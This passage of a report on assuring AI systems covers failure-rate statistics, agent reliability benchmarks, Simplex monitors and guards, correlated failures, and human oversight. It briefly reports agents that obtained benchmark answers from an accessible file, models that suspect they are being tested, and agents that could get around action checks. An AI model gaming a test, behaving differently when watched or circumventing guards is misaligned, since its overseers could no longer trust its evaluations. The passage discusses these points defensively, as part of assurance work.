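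Other estimates also run to billions of miles. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo and notes that all use the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The bell curve suits large counts better than a handful of deaths, but the figure of 275 million miles does not depend on it, because it comes from the exact formula for a record with no deaths.

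In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the RAND work dated. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that he saw nothing dated about the questions, the calculations or the answers. The calculations still hold, but self-driving cars have since covered far more miles. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. In an analysis of those miles, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

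That distance is long enough to measure the injury rate. As a rough illustration, Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles would give about 208 injuries over 270 million miles. A fleet with 82% fewer would have about 37. That is enough to estimate its rate to within a third, so luck cannot explain a difference of that size. For deaths, the distance is only about the one Kalra and Paddock calculated, which assumes that nobody dies.

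Waymo produced the 82% figure itself, so an outsider would want to check that the comparable drivers drove on similar roads, at similar speeds and at similar hours. Waymo also kept changing its software over those miles, so the figure is an average over many versions. Even so, it is strong evidence about ordinary driving, and far more than any trial before launch could have provided. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge the safety of such cars accurately until very many of them were on the roads. Passengers and pedestrians therefore bore part of the risk while this evidence was being collected.

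The record is much weaker evidence about unexpected conditions. On 11 November 2026, California authorities, who decide where driverless cars may operate, barred Waymo's from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries.

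If that is right, the episode would not have added to Waymo's count of injury crashes, although a car driving into a road closure plainly endangers the people working there. Several cars also made the same mistake, as one would expect of a fleet that shares its software, whereas a human driver who misreads a closure does so alone. The 82% figure and the ban are compatible because closures are rare, so handling them badly hardly changes an average over 270 million miles.

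### Starting from earlier evidence

The no-failure formula uses only the results of the trial. Engineers usually know something about the system beforehand, from simulations or an earlier version, and they can include this knowledge with Bayesian statistics. Before the trial, they assign probabilities to the possible values of the miss rate p. They then update these probabilities, called the "prior", using the trial's results.

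A common choice for the prior is the beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, behave roughly like counts of earlier misses and detections. After k misses in n encounters, the engineers replace a with a + k and b with b + n − k. If they start with a = b = 1, which makes every value of p equally likely, and then see no misses, the probability that p exceeds a limit L is (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹. This is almost the same expression as before, and the shuttle still needs about 60,000 encounters. But the result now means that the component has a 95% probability of meeting its limit, if one accepts the prior.

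Suppose the company has already run the same shuttle at another factory and judges that experience equivalent to 30,000 encounters without a miss. It is then about 78% sure that the component meets the limit before the new trial begins, and another 30,000 encounters without a miss will bring it to 95%. The reduction in testing depends on the company's judgement of the earlier experience. If the other factory is drier and better lit, its encounters should count for less, but no formula determines how much less.

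For very rare failures, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior. Without the emergency brake, the company would need 60 million encounters. If it could observe only 60,000, then with a prior of the same form it would have to be 94.98% sure beforehand to be 95% sure afterwards. Ladkin makes the same point, saying that similar calculations hold in a Bayesian framework. If the prior treats every rate as equally likely, a component that has completed 60,000 encounters without a miss has only about an even chance of completing another 60,000 without one.

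Ladkin and Littlewood mention work that gets around part of this limit by combining operating records with evidence that the software has no faults. Reviewers can gather such evidence for a short conventional program by reading it line by line, but a pedestrian detector is certain to have some faults.

The method can also estimate a system's current state rather than its failure rate. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, modelled an unmanned aircraft that uses a neural network to steer along a runway. Their model uses the camera images and the network's outputs to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within two metres of the centre line. They tuned and tested it in a flight simulator, so its probabilities depend on how closely the simulator matches a real runway.

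### One rate for each situation

Most Bayesian estimates produce a single failure rate, which has the same weakness as Waymo's average. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a separate estimate for each situation. The method divides operating conditions by features such as weather and time of day, counts successes and failures for every combination, and calculates an overall rate by weighting each situation by how often it occurs. If the system assigns an 80% probability to being in fog, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the failure count for the alternative.

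A test of this approach used YOLOv12, a recent image detector, on photographs from a large collection of road scenes. Each person in a photograph counted as one trial.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

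Each estimate is (found + 1) / (total + 2), which is the beta calculation with an even prior. In the fog the detector found 5 of 22 people, or 23%, and the prior raises this to 25%. A pessimistic prior would give 22% and an optimistic one 28%. For clear days, the choice of prior makes almost no difference. There was only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The estimate for that case is 33% instead of zero, with very high uncertainty.

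These rates are far too low for a shuttle, but they cover every person in a single photograph, including those far away or half hidden, while the shuttle's limit applies to a whole encounter.

Herd and colleagues' results suggest that detection in fog is inadequate, although they class it among the cases where detection looks adequate but engineers need more data. A detector that finds 65% of people in fog would find five or fewer out of 22 less than once in 10,000 attempts. Some of the 22 may have been in the same photograph and so not independent, but engineers should already treat fog as a weakness and restrict driving in it while they collect more images.

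Suppose that 1% of the shuttle's encounters happen in heavy rain at night. If the component missed one person in 200 in those conditions and nobody otherwise, the company would still meet its overall limit of one miss in 20,000. Only 600 of the 60,000 trial encounters would take place in such rain, and 600 encounters without a miss would support a limit no stricter than one miss in 200. To show that the overall limit also holds on rainy nights, the company would need 60,000 encounters in those conditions. Collecting that many in normal operation would take 6 million encounters in all, or 300,000 hours.

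Dividing situations more finely requires even more data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that with dozens of features, most combinations would have almost no data and the estimates would mostly reflect the prior. They also assume that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, so old results count as much as new ones even if performance has since declined. Mislabeled results can distort the estimates too. The detector appeared to perform better in fog when Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into the foggy category. The method also cannot cover a situation that nobody listed, such as construction closures on freeways if a company had not thought of them.

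### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Developers usually describe a language-model agent by its average accuracy, the share of tasks it completes. Suppose a hospital has two booking agents that each complete 90% of requests. Agent A always succeeds with 90 of 100 kinds of request and always fails with the other ten. Agent B has a 90% chance of success with any request. The hospital can identify the ten kinds that A fails and give them to staff, but it can't do this for B, which may fail on any kind. If the same kind of request comes up eight times in a row, A will succeed every time if it is a kind A can handle, while B has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of doing so if the runs are independent.

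Benchmarks can hide this difference or reverse it. If a tester gives each agent eight attempts at every task and counts a task as solved when at least one succeeds, A scores 90% and B almost 100%. If the tester requires all eight to succeed, A still scores 90% but B scores only 43%. The hospital needs the stricter count, because a patient whose scan disappears from the calendar isn't helped by the fact that the agent would have succeeded on seven other attempts.

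Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measure this and several related properties in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026). They later expanded the study from the 14 models in their announcement, *New Paper*, to 15. They use twelve measures, grouped into four "dimensions".

| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes of repeated runs; the mix of actions; the order of actions; the time and money used |
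| Robustness | Accuracy before and after tool failures, changes in data formats or tools, and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Stated confidence with the actual success rate; confidence on successes with confidence on failures; a score that combines both |
| Safety | The share of tasks without a broken rule; the severity of the violations |

This idea of reliability is broader than a probability of success, and it can give odd results. For a task with success rate s, the score for consistent outcomes is (2s − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 17% of its tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, mainly because it fails so consistently. Another agent completes 50% and scores 0.55. A hospital should therefore read consistency together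 with accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with five rewordings, with altered data formats, and with a 20% chance of tool faults. They also asked each agent how confident it was.

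Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steeply but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, and their costs fluctuated. Most agents handled broken tools well. Rewording a request caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may run a quite different search.

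The hospital might want to send requests to a clerk when the model's confidence is low. Newer models estimate their average success rate better, but an accurate average does not identify which requests the clerk should check. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

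Two later corrections affect how far the early results can be trusted. The original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. Under the corrected formula, the first agent scores 0.36. The Princeton researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they could open and from public websites, and that a folder name revealed which benchmark they were taking. The researchers fixed these problems and report that the general trend still holds.

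Improvements in accuracy can make agents more reliable, though Rabanser and colleagues argue that they ensure reliability only in the limit of perfect accuracy. If agent B succeeded 99.9% of the time, its chance of eight successes in a row would be above 99%. Newer models are also getting more consistent on some tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models three times on each of 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a tool for building websites. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of its 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once. Three of its five failures therefore came from one task, and it solved 18 or 19 tasks every time. If the failures had fallen at random, it would be expected to solve about 16 tasks every time. This pattern is closer to agent A's than to agent B's, though 21 tasks are too few to settle the matter.

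Benchmarks of this size cannot support a claim about rare failures either. The airline benchmark has 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 that contained errors. Running each task five times gives 130 runs. Even if an agent broke no rule in any of them, the no-failure formula would rule out only violation rates above about 2.3%, and the evidence is weaker than that because repeated runs of one task are not independent. If the hospital will accept one wrongly cancelled appointment in 10,000 requests, it needs about 30,000 requests without one to show that the agent meets that limit. It also needs a dependable way to spot errors, whereas the study used another language model, GPT-4o, to judge violations.

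Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one evaluation in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 suspected this in 96% of cases.

The hospital can get better evidence by running the agent in "shadow mode". The agent and a clerk both handle patients' real requests, but only the clerk's bookings take effect. The agent is therefore tested on the mix of requests that patients actually make, and the hospital can count the cases where the two differ. Someone still has to decide who was right in each case, since clerks make mistakes too. If the agent and the clerk make the same mistake, nobody will notice it.

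## Monitors, guards and safe fallback

The shuttle company cannot run the 60 million encounters it would need before it could rely on its perception component alone, so it added an emergency brake. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes this approach, the "dependability" perspective, from the "trustworthy" perspective, in which engineers try to assure the AI component itself. Engineers who take the dependability perspective doubt that anyone will ever understand the component well enough to do that, so they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts, called guards, many of which they can assure by ordinary means.

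### Trust the component or guard it

Guards are worth using because engineers can know how they work. A radar brake may need only a few pages of code, which a reviewer can read line by line. Developers of language models, by contrast, use further training to suppress harmful answers. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that this is bound to be imperfect because a model has huge numbers of defects, each of them rare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that a guard is no harder to verify when the controller it protects against becomes more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when that controller changes.

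One reason to improve the component itself is that simple guards are limited. A basic radar can detect an object ahead but can't distinguish a child from a cardboard box. A guard that can probably needs a neural network of its own, which brings back the original problem. Guards can also stop a shuttle but can't make it drive well, and a shuttle that needs its guard to step in every few minutes is of little use. For a paragraph of medical advice, there may be no simple check at all.

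Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this and describe a spectrum between the two perspectives. In the 2025 paper they more bluntly urge engineers to stop trying to align AI models and to use AI safely instead. That goes too far, because they also expect that other AI will often have to check a language model's output, and they want these checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Somebody therefore has to make the checkers trustworthy. It is sensible to guard against hazards that engineers can define simply, such as driving into an obstacle, and to work on the component itself for the rest, and the shuttle's risk budget includes both.

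### A complex controller with a simple backup

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which combines an AI controller with a simple backup, a monitor and a switch. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The AI controller proposes a command, such as continuing at 20 kilometres an hour.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the system within its limits after that command.
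3. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch hands control to the backup, which brakes.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) aims to limit the AI controller's authority, not to make the controller fully verifiable. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea without AI. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it runs a complex flight controller alongside a secondary one based on the older 747, and the secondary controller keeps the aircraft within the range of flight that the earlier design allowed.

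The monitor must act before the system reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no braking can save it. The monitor therefore has to use a stricter boundary, which encloses only the states from which the backup can still succeed. For a vehicle at speed v, with braking a and a delay t before the brakes act, the distance d to a person ahead must satisfy

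d ≥ vt + v²/(2a).

With the shuttle's half-second delay and braking of 3 metres per second squared, this gives the eight metres used earlier. But if the monitor checks only ten times a second, the shuttle can travel another 0.56 metres before the next check, so the switch has to act at about 8.5 metres. If worn brakes slow the shuttle at only 2 metres per second squared, the switch has to act at about 11 metres.

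The engineers must prove that the backup succeeds from every state inside the boundary, that the switch acts in time even with the longest possible delay, and that the AI controller cannot block the monitor, for example by using up the processor time on a computer they share. The proof depends on a mathematical model of the vehicle, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the real vehicle deviates significantly from that model.

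Some designs relax the requirement to prove in advance that the backup is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In its case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

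The designers also have to decide when the AI controller gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the traditional design never returns control, and presents a version that can. The shuttle would be useless if a single stop took it out of service for the day. But if the AI controller regained control as soon as the distance reached 8.5 metres, the shuttle might brake and release repeatedly. Requiring a larger distance before control returns, such as 12 metres, would prevent that.

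The hardest thing to prove about a monitor is that it has the right information. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* describes a self-driving golf cart whose monitor used LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, to find obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests the LiDAR failed to detect one such obstacle or misjudged its distance, so the testers moved the obstacle to where the LiDAR could detect it. The cart then braked, but the project's analysis of the log showed that it should have braked much earlier. The fault had not appeared in simulation.

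### An F-16 that recovered by itself

In May 2016 a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the student's instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. At about the time of the instructor's third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

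The main controller in this case was a person, but the monitor does not depend on how the main controller works. A more important difference from the shuttle is that terrain does not move. An aircraft can compare its path with a stored terrain map, but no map shows where pedestrians will be, so monitoring the shuttle is much harder. A single rescue also proves only that the system can work. Estimating its reliability would require knowing how often it failed to act and how often it acted needlessly, since pilots may turn off a system that keeps interfering.

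### When stopping is not safe

Under Malaysia's principle, systems should be "fail-safe by default". To satisfy it, a designer has to name a harmless state for each kind of failure and show that the system can reach it with the parts that still work. The state must also stay harmless for long enough.

Stopping is not always safe, even for the factory shuttle. If its route crosses a railway siding, stopping on the tracks may be the most dangerous thing it could do, so it should finish crossing first. Hobbs and colleagues describe backups in which an aircraft circles in clear airspace or a spacecraft stays in a safe orbit. In their spacecraft example, a state counts as safe only if the craft still has fuel. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that stopping immediately can also be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone.

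A failure can look like normal operation. Suppose a hospital ward uses an AI component to suppress false alarms from heart monitors. If the component crashes and blocks every alarm, the nurses hear silence, just as they would if all the patients were well. A safer design has the component send a signal every second. When the signal stops, a simple timer lets every alarm through. This protects the patients again, but the nurses now have to deal with all the false alarms. They may start to ignore them, so the arrangement might be acceptable for one shift but not for a month.

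The alarm system has gone into reduced operation rather than failing safe by stopping, so it still provides the most important part of its service. Reduced operation usually requires more evidence than stopping does, because the remaining parts have to keep working.

Suppose the shuttle's cameras fail once in 1,000 hours and it then crawls to a parking bay at 5 kilometres an hour, relying on the emergency brake alone. If the crawl takes ten minutes, the shuttle will meet about 3.3 people. The brake misses one in 1,000, so the crawl adds about 3.3 dangerous missed stops per million hours, more than three times the shuttle's whole allowance. A one-minute crawl would add only 0.33. The low speed would make any collision less severe, but the engineers should still limit how long the shuttle may drive this way.

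### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A distance limit helps only if the system detects that something is there. Engineers therefore often add a detector that estimates whether an input resembles the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of monitors for perception, justifies such checks on the grounds that a system should not blindly rely on a learned component's output for safety-critical decisions.

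SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, uses an autoencoder as a detector of this kind. The autoencoder let through about 7% of the camera network's false detections, but it also rejected pedestrians in about 3% of the images taken within 50 metres. A detector's miss rate can be very different for other kinds of unfamiliar input.

A false-alarm rate that looks low for single images can be far too high for a vehicle. The shuttle is allowed at most one unnecessary hard stop in 100 hours, during which it processes 3.6 million images at ten a second. A detector that wrongly rejected 3% of them would raise an alarm about every three seconds. Requiring five alarms in a row before stopping would help less than it seems, because false alarms cluster, as misses do.

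The shuttle could instead slow down when the detector raises an alarm. At 10 kilometres an hour it can stop within 2.7 metres, about a third of the usual distance, and passengers would barely notice the braking. But unless the detector raised far fewer false alarms, the shuttle would spend most of the day at half speed.

Asaadi and colleagues included an alarm of this kind in their model of the aircraft that steers along a runway. When the alarm flags an image as unfamiliar, the model no longer relies on that image to estimate the aircraft's position. The system can then respond to the uncertainty before the aircraft drifts off the centre line, for example by slowing down.

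However, a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. It may recognise a person in a costume that appeared in none of its training images, yet miss a person in ordinary clothes against the low sun, even though many training images looked similar. The detector would raise a needless alarm about the first image and miss the dangerous error in the second. A high score on a collection of unfamiliar images therefore does not show how many missed pedestrians the detector would catch. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes a similar difficulty in relating benchmark results for learned sensors to the rate of failures per demand, which a safety argument needs.

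Comparing two different sensors avoids part of this problem. The same work mentions comparing distances from LiDAR with those from a stereo camera. But when two sensors disagree, there is no majority to follow. If the shuttle brakes whenever either sensor detects a person, it misses fewer people but also stops for the false alarms of both. Two sensors that each cause one needless stop in 100 hours would together cause about two.

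### Layers that fail together

The calculation for the shuttle's two layers assumed that they fail independently. Suppose the emergency brake misses one person in 1,000 overall, as required, but one in 20 of the people the perception component has missed, because both fail in fog. The table shows what happens in a million operating hours, or 20 million encounters.

| | Independent failures | Both fail in fog |
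|---|---|---|
| People missed by perception | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People missed by the brake | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| People missed by both | 1 | 50 |

The shuttle now has 50 times as many dangerous missed stops as its limit allows. The fleet of a hundred shuttles would have a dangerous missed stop about every 17 days. Each layer still meets its own criterion, so testing the two layers separately would not reveal the problem.

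Even infrequent fog can produce this result. Suppose that one encounter in 200 happens in fog, that half of the perception component's misses happen then, and that the brake misses one person in ten in fog and one in 2,000 otherwise. The brake then misses about one person in 1,000 overall, but about one in 20 when perception has failed. This can happen even if the two layers fail independently within each kind of weather, because fog makes the task harder for both.

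One possible remedy is not to run the shuttle in fog, which would reduce the chance of both layers missing someone to about a quarter of the limit. To stay within the limit, a fog sensor could miss the fog in at most about 1.5% of foggy encounters.

Experiments with ordinary software raise similar concerns. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* reviews a NASA-funded experiment on missile detection and a programming competition with many thousands of entries. On average, using two different programs instead of one reduced the probability of failure by a factor of ten to a hundred. This improvement is large, but much smaller than would be expected if good programs failed independently. One explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

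Engineers look for common causes of failure by listing everything that two layers share. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* names software, communication, calibration and power. For the shuttle, the list should also include the weather, the mounting bracket, the training images and the technician who cleans both sensors. For each item, the engineers ask whether one fault could disable both layers. Where possible, they test this by cutting the power, covering the lenses or running both layers in artificial fog. The functional safety standard IEC 61508 has a scoring method for estimating what share of failures will be common to both channels, based on factors such as their physical separation and how much their designs differ. The score depends largely on judgement, so measurements are better where engineers can get them.

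A few dozen measurements can reveal a strong connection between the layers. If the brake misses one in 20 of the people perception has missed, a record of 60 genuine perception failures has about a 95% chance of including at least one joint miss. The company should therefore save every perception failure, from any trial, and replay or re-stage it for the brake. Sixty failures without a joint miss would still be far too few to establish a rate of one in 1,000.

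The measurements also go out of date when the engineers retrain the network. Researchers on the golf-cart project tested a network that classifies computer traffic as clean or hostile. Retraining on more data raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%, but of 170,603 test cases, it got 784 wrong that it had got right before. If a camera network had been catching a kind of obstacle that the LiDAR misses, retraining could remove that protection even while improving the network's accuracy. The project did not show that this happens between cameras and LiDAR, but found no reason to rule it out. This limits the advantage that Hobbs and colleagues claim for guards. The shuttle's engineers need not verify the brake's code again after retraining the network, but they do have to check again how often the network and the brake fail together.

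### When there is no simple check

For a language model, the design works best at the point where the model's output would trigger an action. Ordinary software can check each command from the hospital's booking agent before it reaches the calendar, whatever else the agent writes. It can check that the appointment belongs to the patient in the conversation, that the new time is free, and that the patient has confirmed a cancellation. If a check fails, the backup leaves the calendar unchanged and passes the request to a clerk.

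Such rules have to cover results as well as commands. If the hospital forbids the agent to cancel scans but lets it move them freely, the agent could move a scan to a date years away, which would affect the patient in much the same way as cancelling it. An agent trying to complete a task may find a way around the brake that the designers overlooked, whereas a camera network does not look for one.

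If the hospital also lets the model answer medical questions, its answers are harder to check, because no short program can decide whether a paragraph about chest pain is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that conventional software can still check some AI-generated solutions. For example, a program could compare any dose in the answer with the limits in an approved table. They also suggest running several copies of a model on slightly different inputs. This can reveal answers that vary with the wording, but not a mistake that every copy makes.

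For the rest, the hospital would need a second model as a checker. Suppose that ten in 10,000 answers are harmful, and that the checker catches nine of them but also stops 2% of the harmless ones. The hospital would have to review about 209 answers, and one harmful answer would reach a patient. That may well be worth the nurses' time. But adding another checker that also catches nine in ten would not necessarily reduce the harm by another factor of ten. If the models were trained on much the same text, they may make the same errors, just as fog can affect all of the shuttle's sensors at once.

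The hospital also needs a fallback reply to send when the checker stops an answer. "Please call the ward" is harmless if the question was about parking, but not if someone is describing a heart attack and nobody is answering the phone. In that case, the fallback should direct the patient to the emergency number at once. A simple list of warning words could trigger that reply without either model, though the list would produce many false alarms and miss unusual descriptions. For the remaining cases, the fallback is a person, who has to be available and able to judge the answer in time.

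## Keeping people able to intervene

When a checker stops one of the hospital model's answers, a nurse has to decide what to tell the patient. The shuttle's remote operator similarly has to decide what to do when the vehicle behaves oddly and the emergency brake does not engage. Both arrangements formally count as human control, but whether either person could prevent harm depends on what they can see, how much time they have and whether their commands take effect.

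### What the official texts mean by control

The Malaysian guidelines keep human oversight apart from "ultimate controllability", under the principle of human benefit and happiness. The stated aim there is to protect human autonomy, which is a different matter from stopping a vehicle. MOSTI defines three kinds of oversight:

| Term | MOSTI's definition | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People can intervene in every decision cycle | A clerk can change or refuse each booking |
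| Human-on-the-loop | People can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation | Staff help to design the booking agent and watch it work |
| Human-in-command | People can oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it | Managers let the agent book appointments but not answer medical questions |

Human-in-the-loop control, in which a person can intervene in every decision cycle, would be impossible for a shuttle that makes ten decisions a second. The European expert guidelines, whose wording MOSTI follows closely, state that such intervention is often neither possible nor desirable, but MOSTI omits this. Read literally, MOSTI's definition of human-on-the-loop lets people intervene during design but only monitor the system once it is running, so a system whose operator has no stop button would satisfy it. "Ultimate controllability" would rule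 this out, but MOSTI does not connect the two passages.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about what the overseer must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on its output
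- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so an assessor has much to decide. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak goal, because people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

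Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do serious harm.

The international specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), requires a controllable system to be able to show its state to a controller, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions. It calls controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight", which is accurate because a system can meet both requirements with nobody watching. The controller need not be human. The shuttle's emergency brake could qualify as one, so a system can be controllable in this sense even if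 no person could stop it in time.

### Conditions that a tester can check

An assessor needs to know whether a particular person could use the control the design provides on an ordinary shift. For the shuttle's remote operator, five conditions must hold, and a tester can measure each one.

| Condition | What a test would measure |
|---|---|
| The operator can see the shuttle's state | How often, and how soon, the screen shows a fault that the testers have introduced, such as a covered lens |
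| The operator understands it | How often the operator can say what the shuttle will do next when the testers blank the screen |
| The operator has time | The time from the first visible sign of danger to the operator's command, compared with the time available |
| The operator has the authority and means to act | How often operators stop the shuttle when they should, even if this delays passengers, and whether they can reach the button |
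| The action works | The share of stop commands that the shuttle obeys and the time it takes to reach a safe state, including over a poor radio link |

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 99% of emergencies, independently of the others, all five would hold in only about 95%. For the shuttle to halt in 999 of 1,000 trials, each condition could fail in only about one trial in 5,000.

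An operator's authority to stop the system is easy to overlook because it depends on the employer. An operator whose manager complains about every needless stop will hesitate before the next one. The company can find out whether this is happening by staging doubtful cases during normal shifts and seeing who presses the stop button.

The choice of operators for a trial matters as much as the measurements. In Tempe, the usual operator did not brake in time, but an alert volunteer who knew they were being tested might well have. The company therefore needs to run unannounced trials with its usual operators, including some near the end of a long, uneventful shift.

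### How quickly people take over

Researchers have studied the time condition most closely in cars. In a typical experiment, a driver reads or watches a video while a simulated car drives itself. The car then asks the driver to take over, and researchers measure the time until the driver deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on such handovers. Across 520 results that earlier researchers had collected, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

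Takeover times also have a long tail of late responses, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 20 kilometres an hour when a person steps out 40 metres ahead. It needs about eight metres to stop, so the operator has about 5.8 seconds to respond. The review's 2025 version lists an experiment in which young drivers in dense traffic took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If those times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail, about 45 responses in 1,000 would take longer than 5.8 seconds, and the shuttle would miss its target of 999 successes in 1,000. The slowest response in 1,000 would take over nine seconds. To allow nine seconds, the engineers would have to reduce the shuttle's speed to about 14 kilometres an hour.

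Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning to take over, although some have found that drivers are still poorly aware of the situation by then. Recommended warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues found that these exceed takeover times by about six seconds on average. Drivers need the extra time to grasp the situation and complete a manoeuvre after first touching the brake. But a very long warning can make takeovers worse, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

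In all these experiments the car detects that it needs help. A network that misses a pedestrian issues no takeover request, so the shuttle's operator would have to notice the danger unprompted. Drivers of ordinary cars with automated steering and speed control are in much the same position. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 real takeovers by 364 drivers and examined 6,206 in which the driver continued along the lane or behind another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to a collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average danger peaked about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

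These figures show that a car is not yet safe when its driver takes control. They do not show that handovers cause danger, since drivers often take over because a gap is closing, and braking takes time to reopen it. A tester should keep measuring until the conflict is over, and the shuttle's automatic brake should stay active throughout the handover.

### Whether people catch wrong advice

The nurse who reviews a medical answer usually has more time than the operator but a harder judgement to make. Experimenters study such judgements by inserting errors into an AI system's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received sound recommendations,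 and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors given only sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Three of the six recommendations were sound for both groups, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70% of each group used the advice, though nobody had to. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

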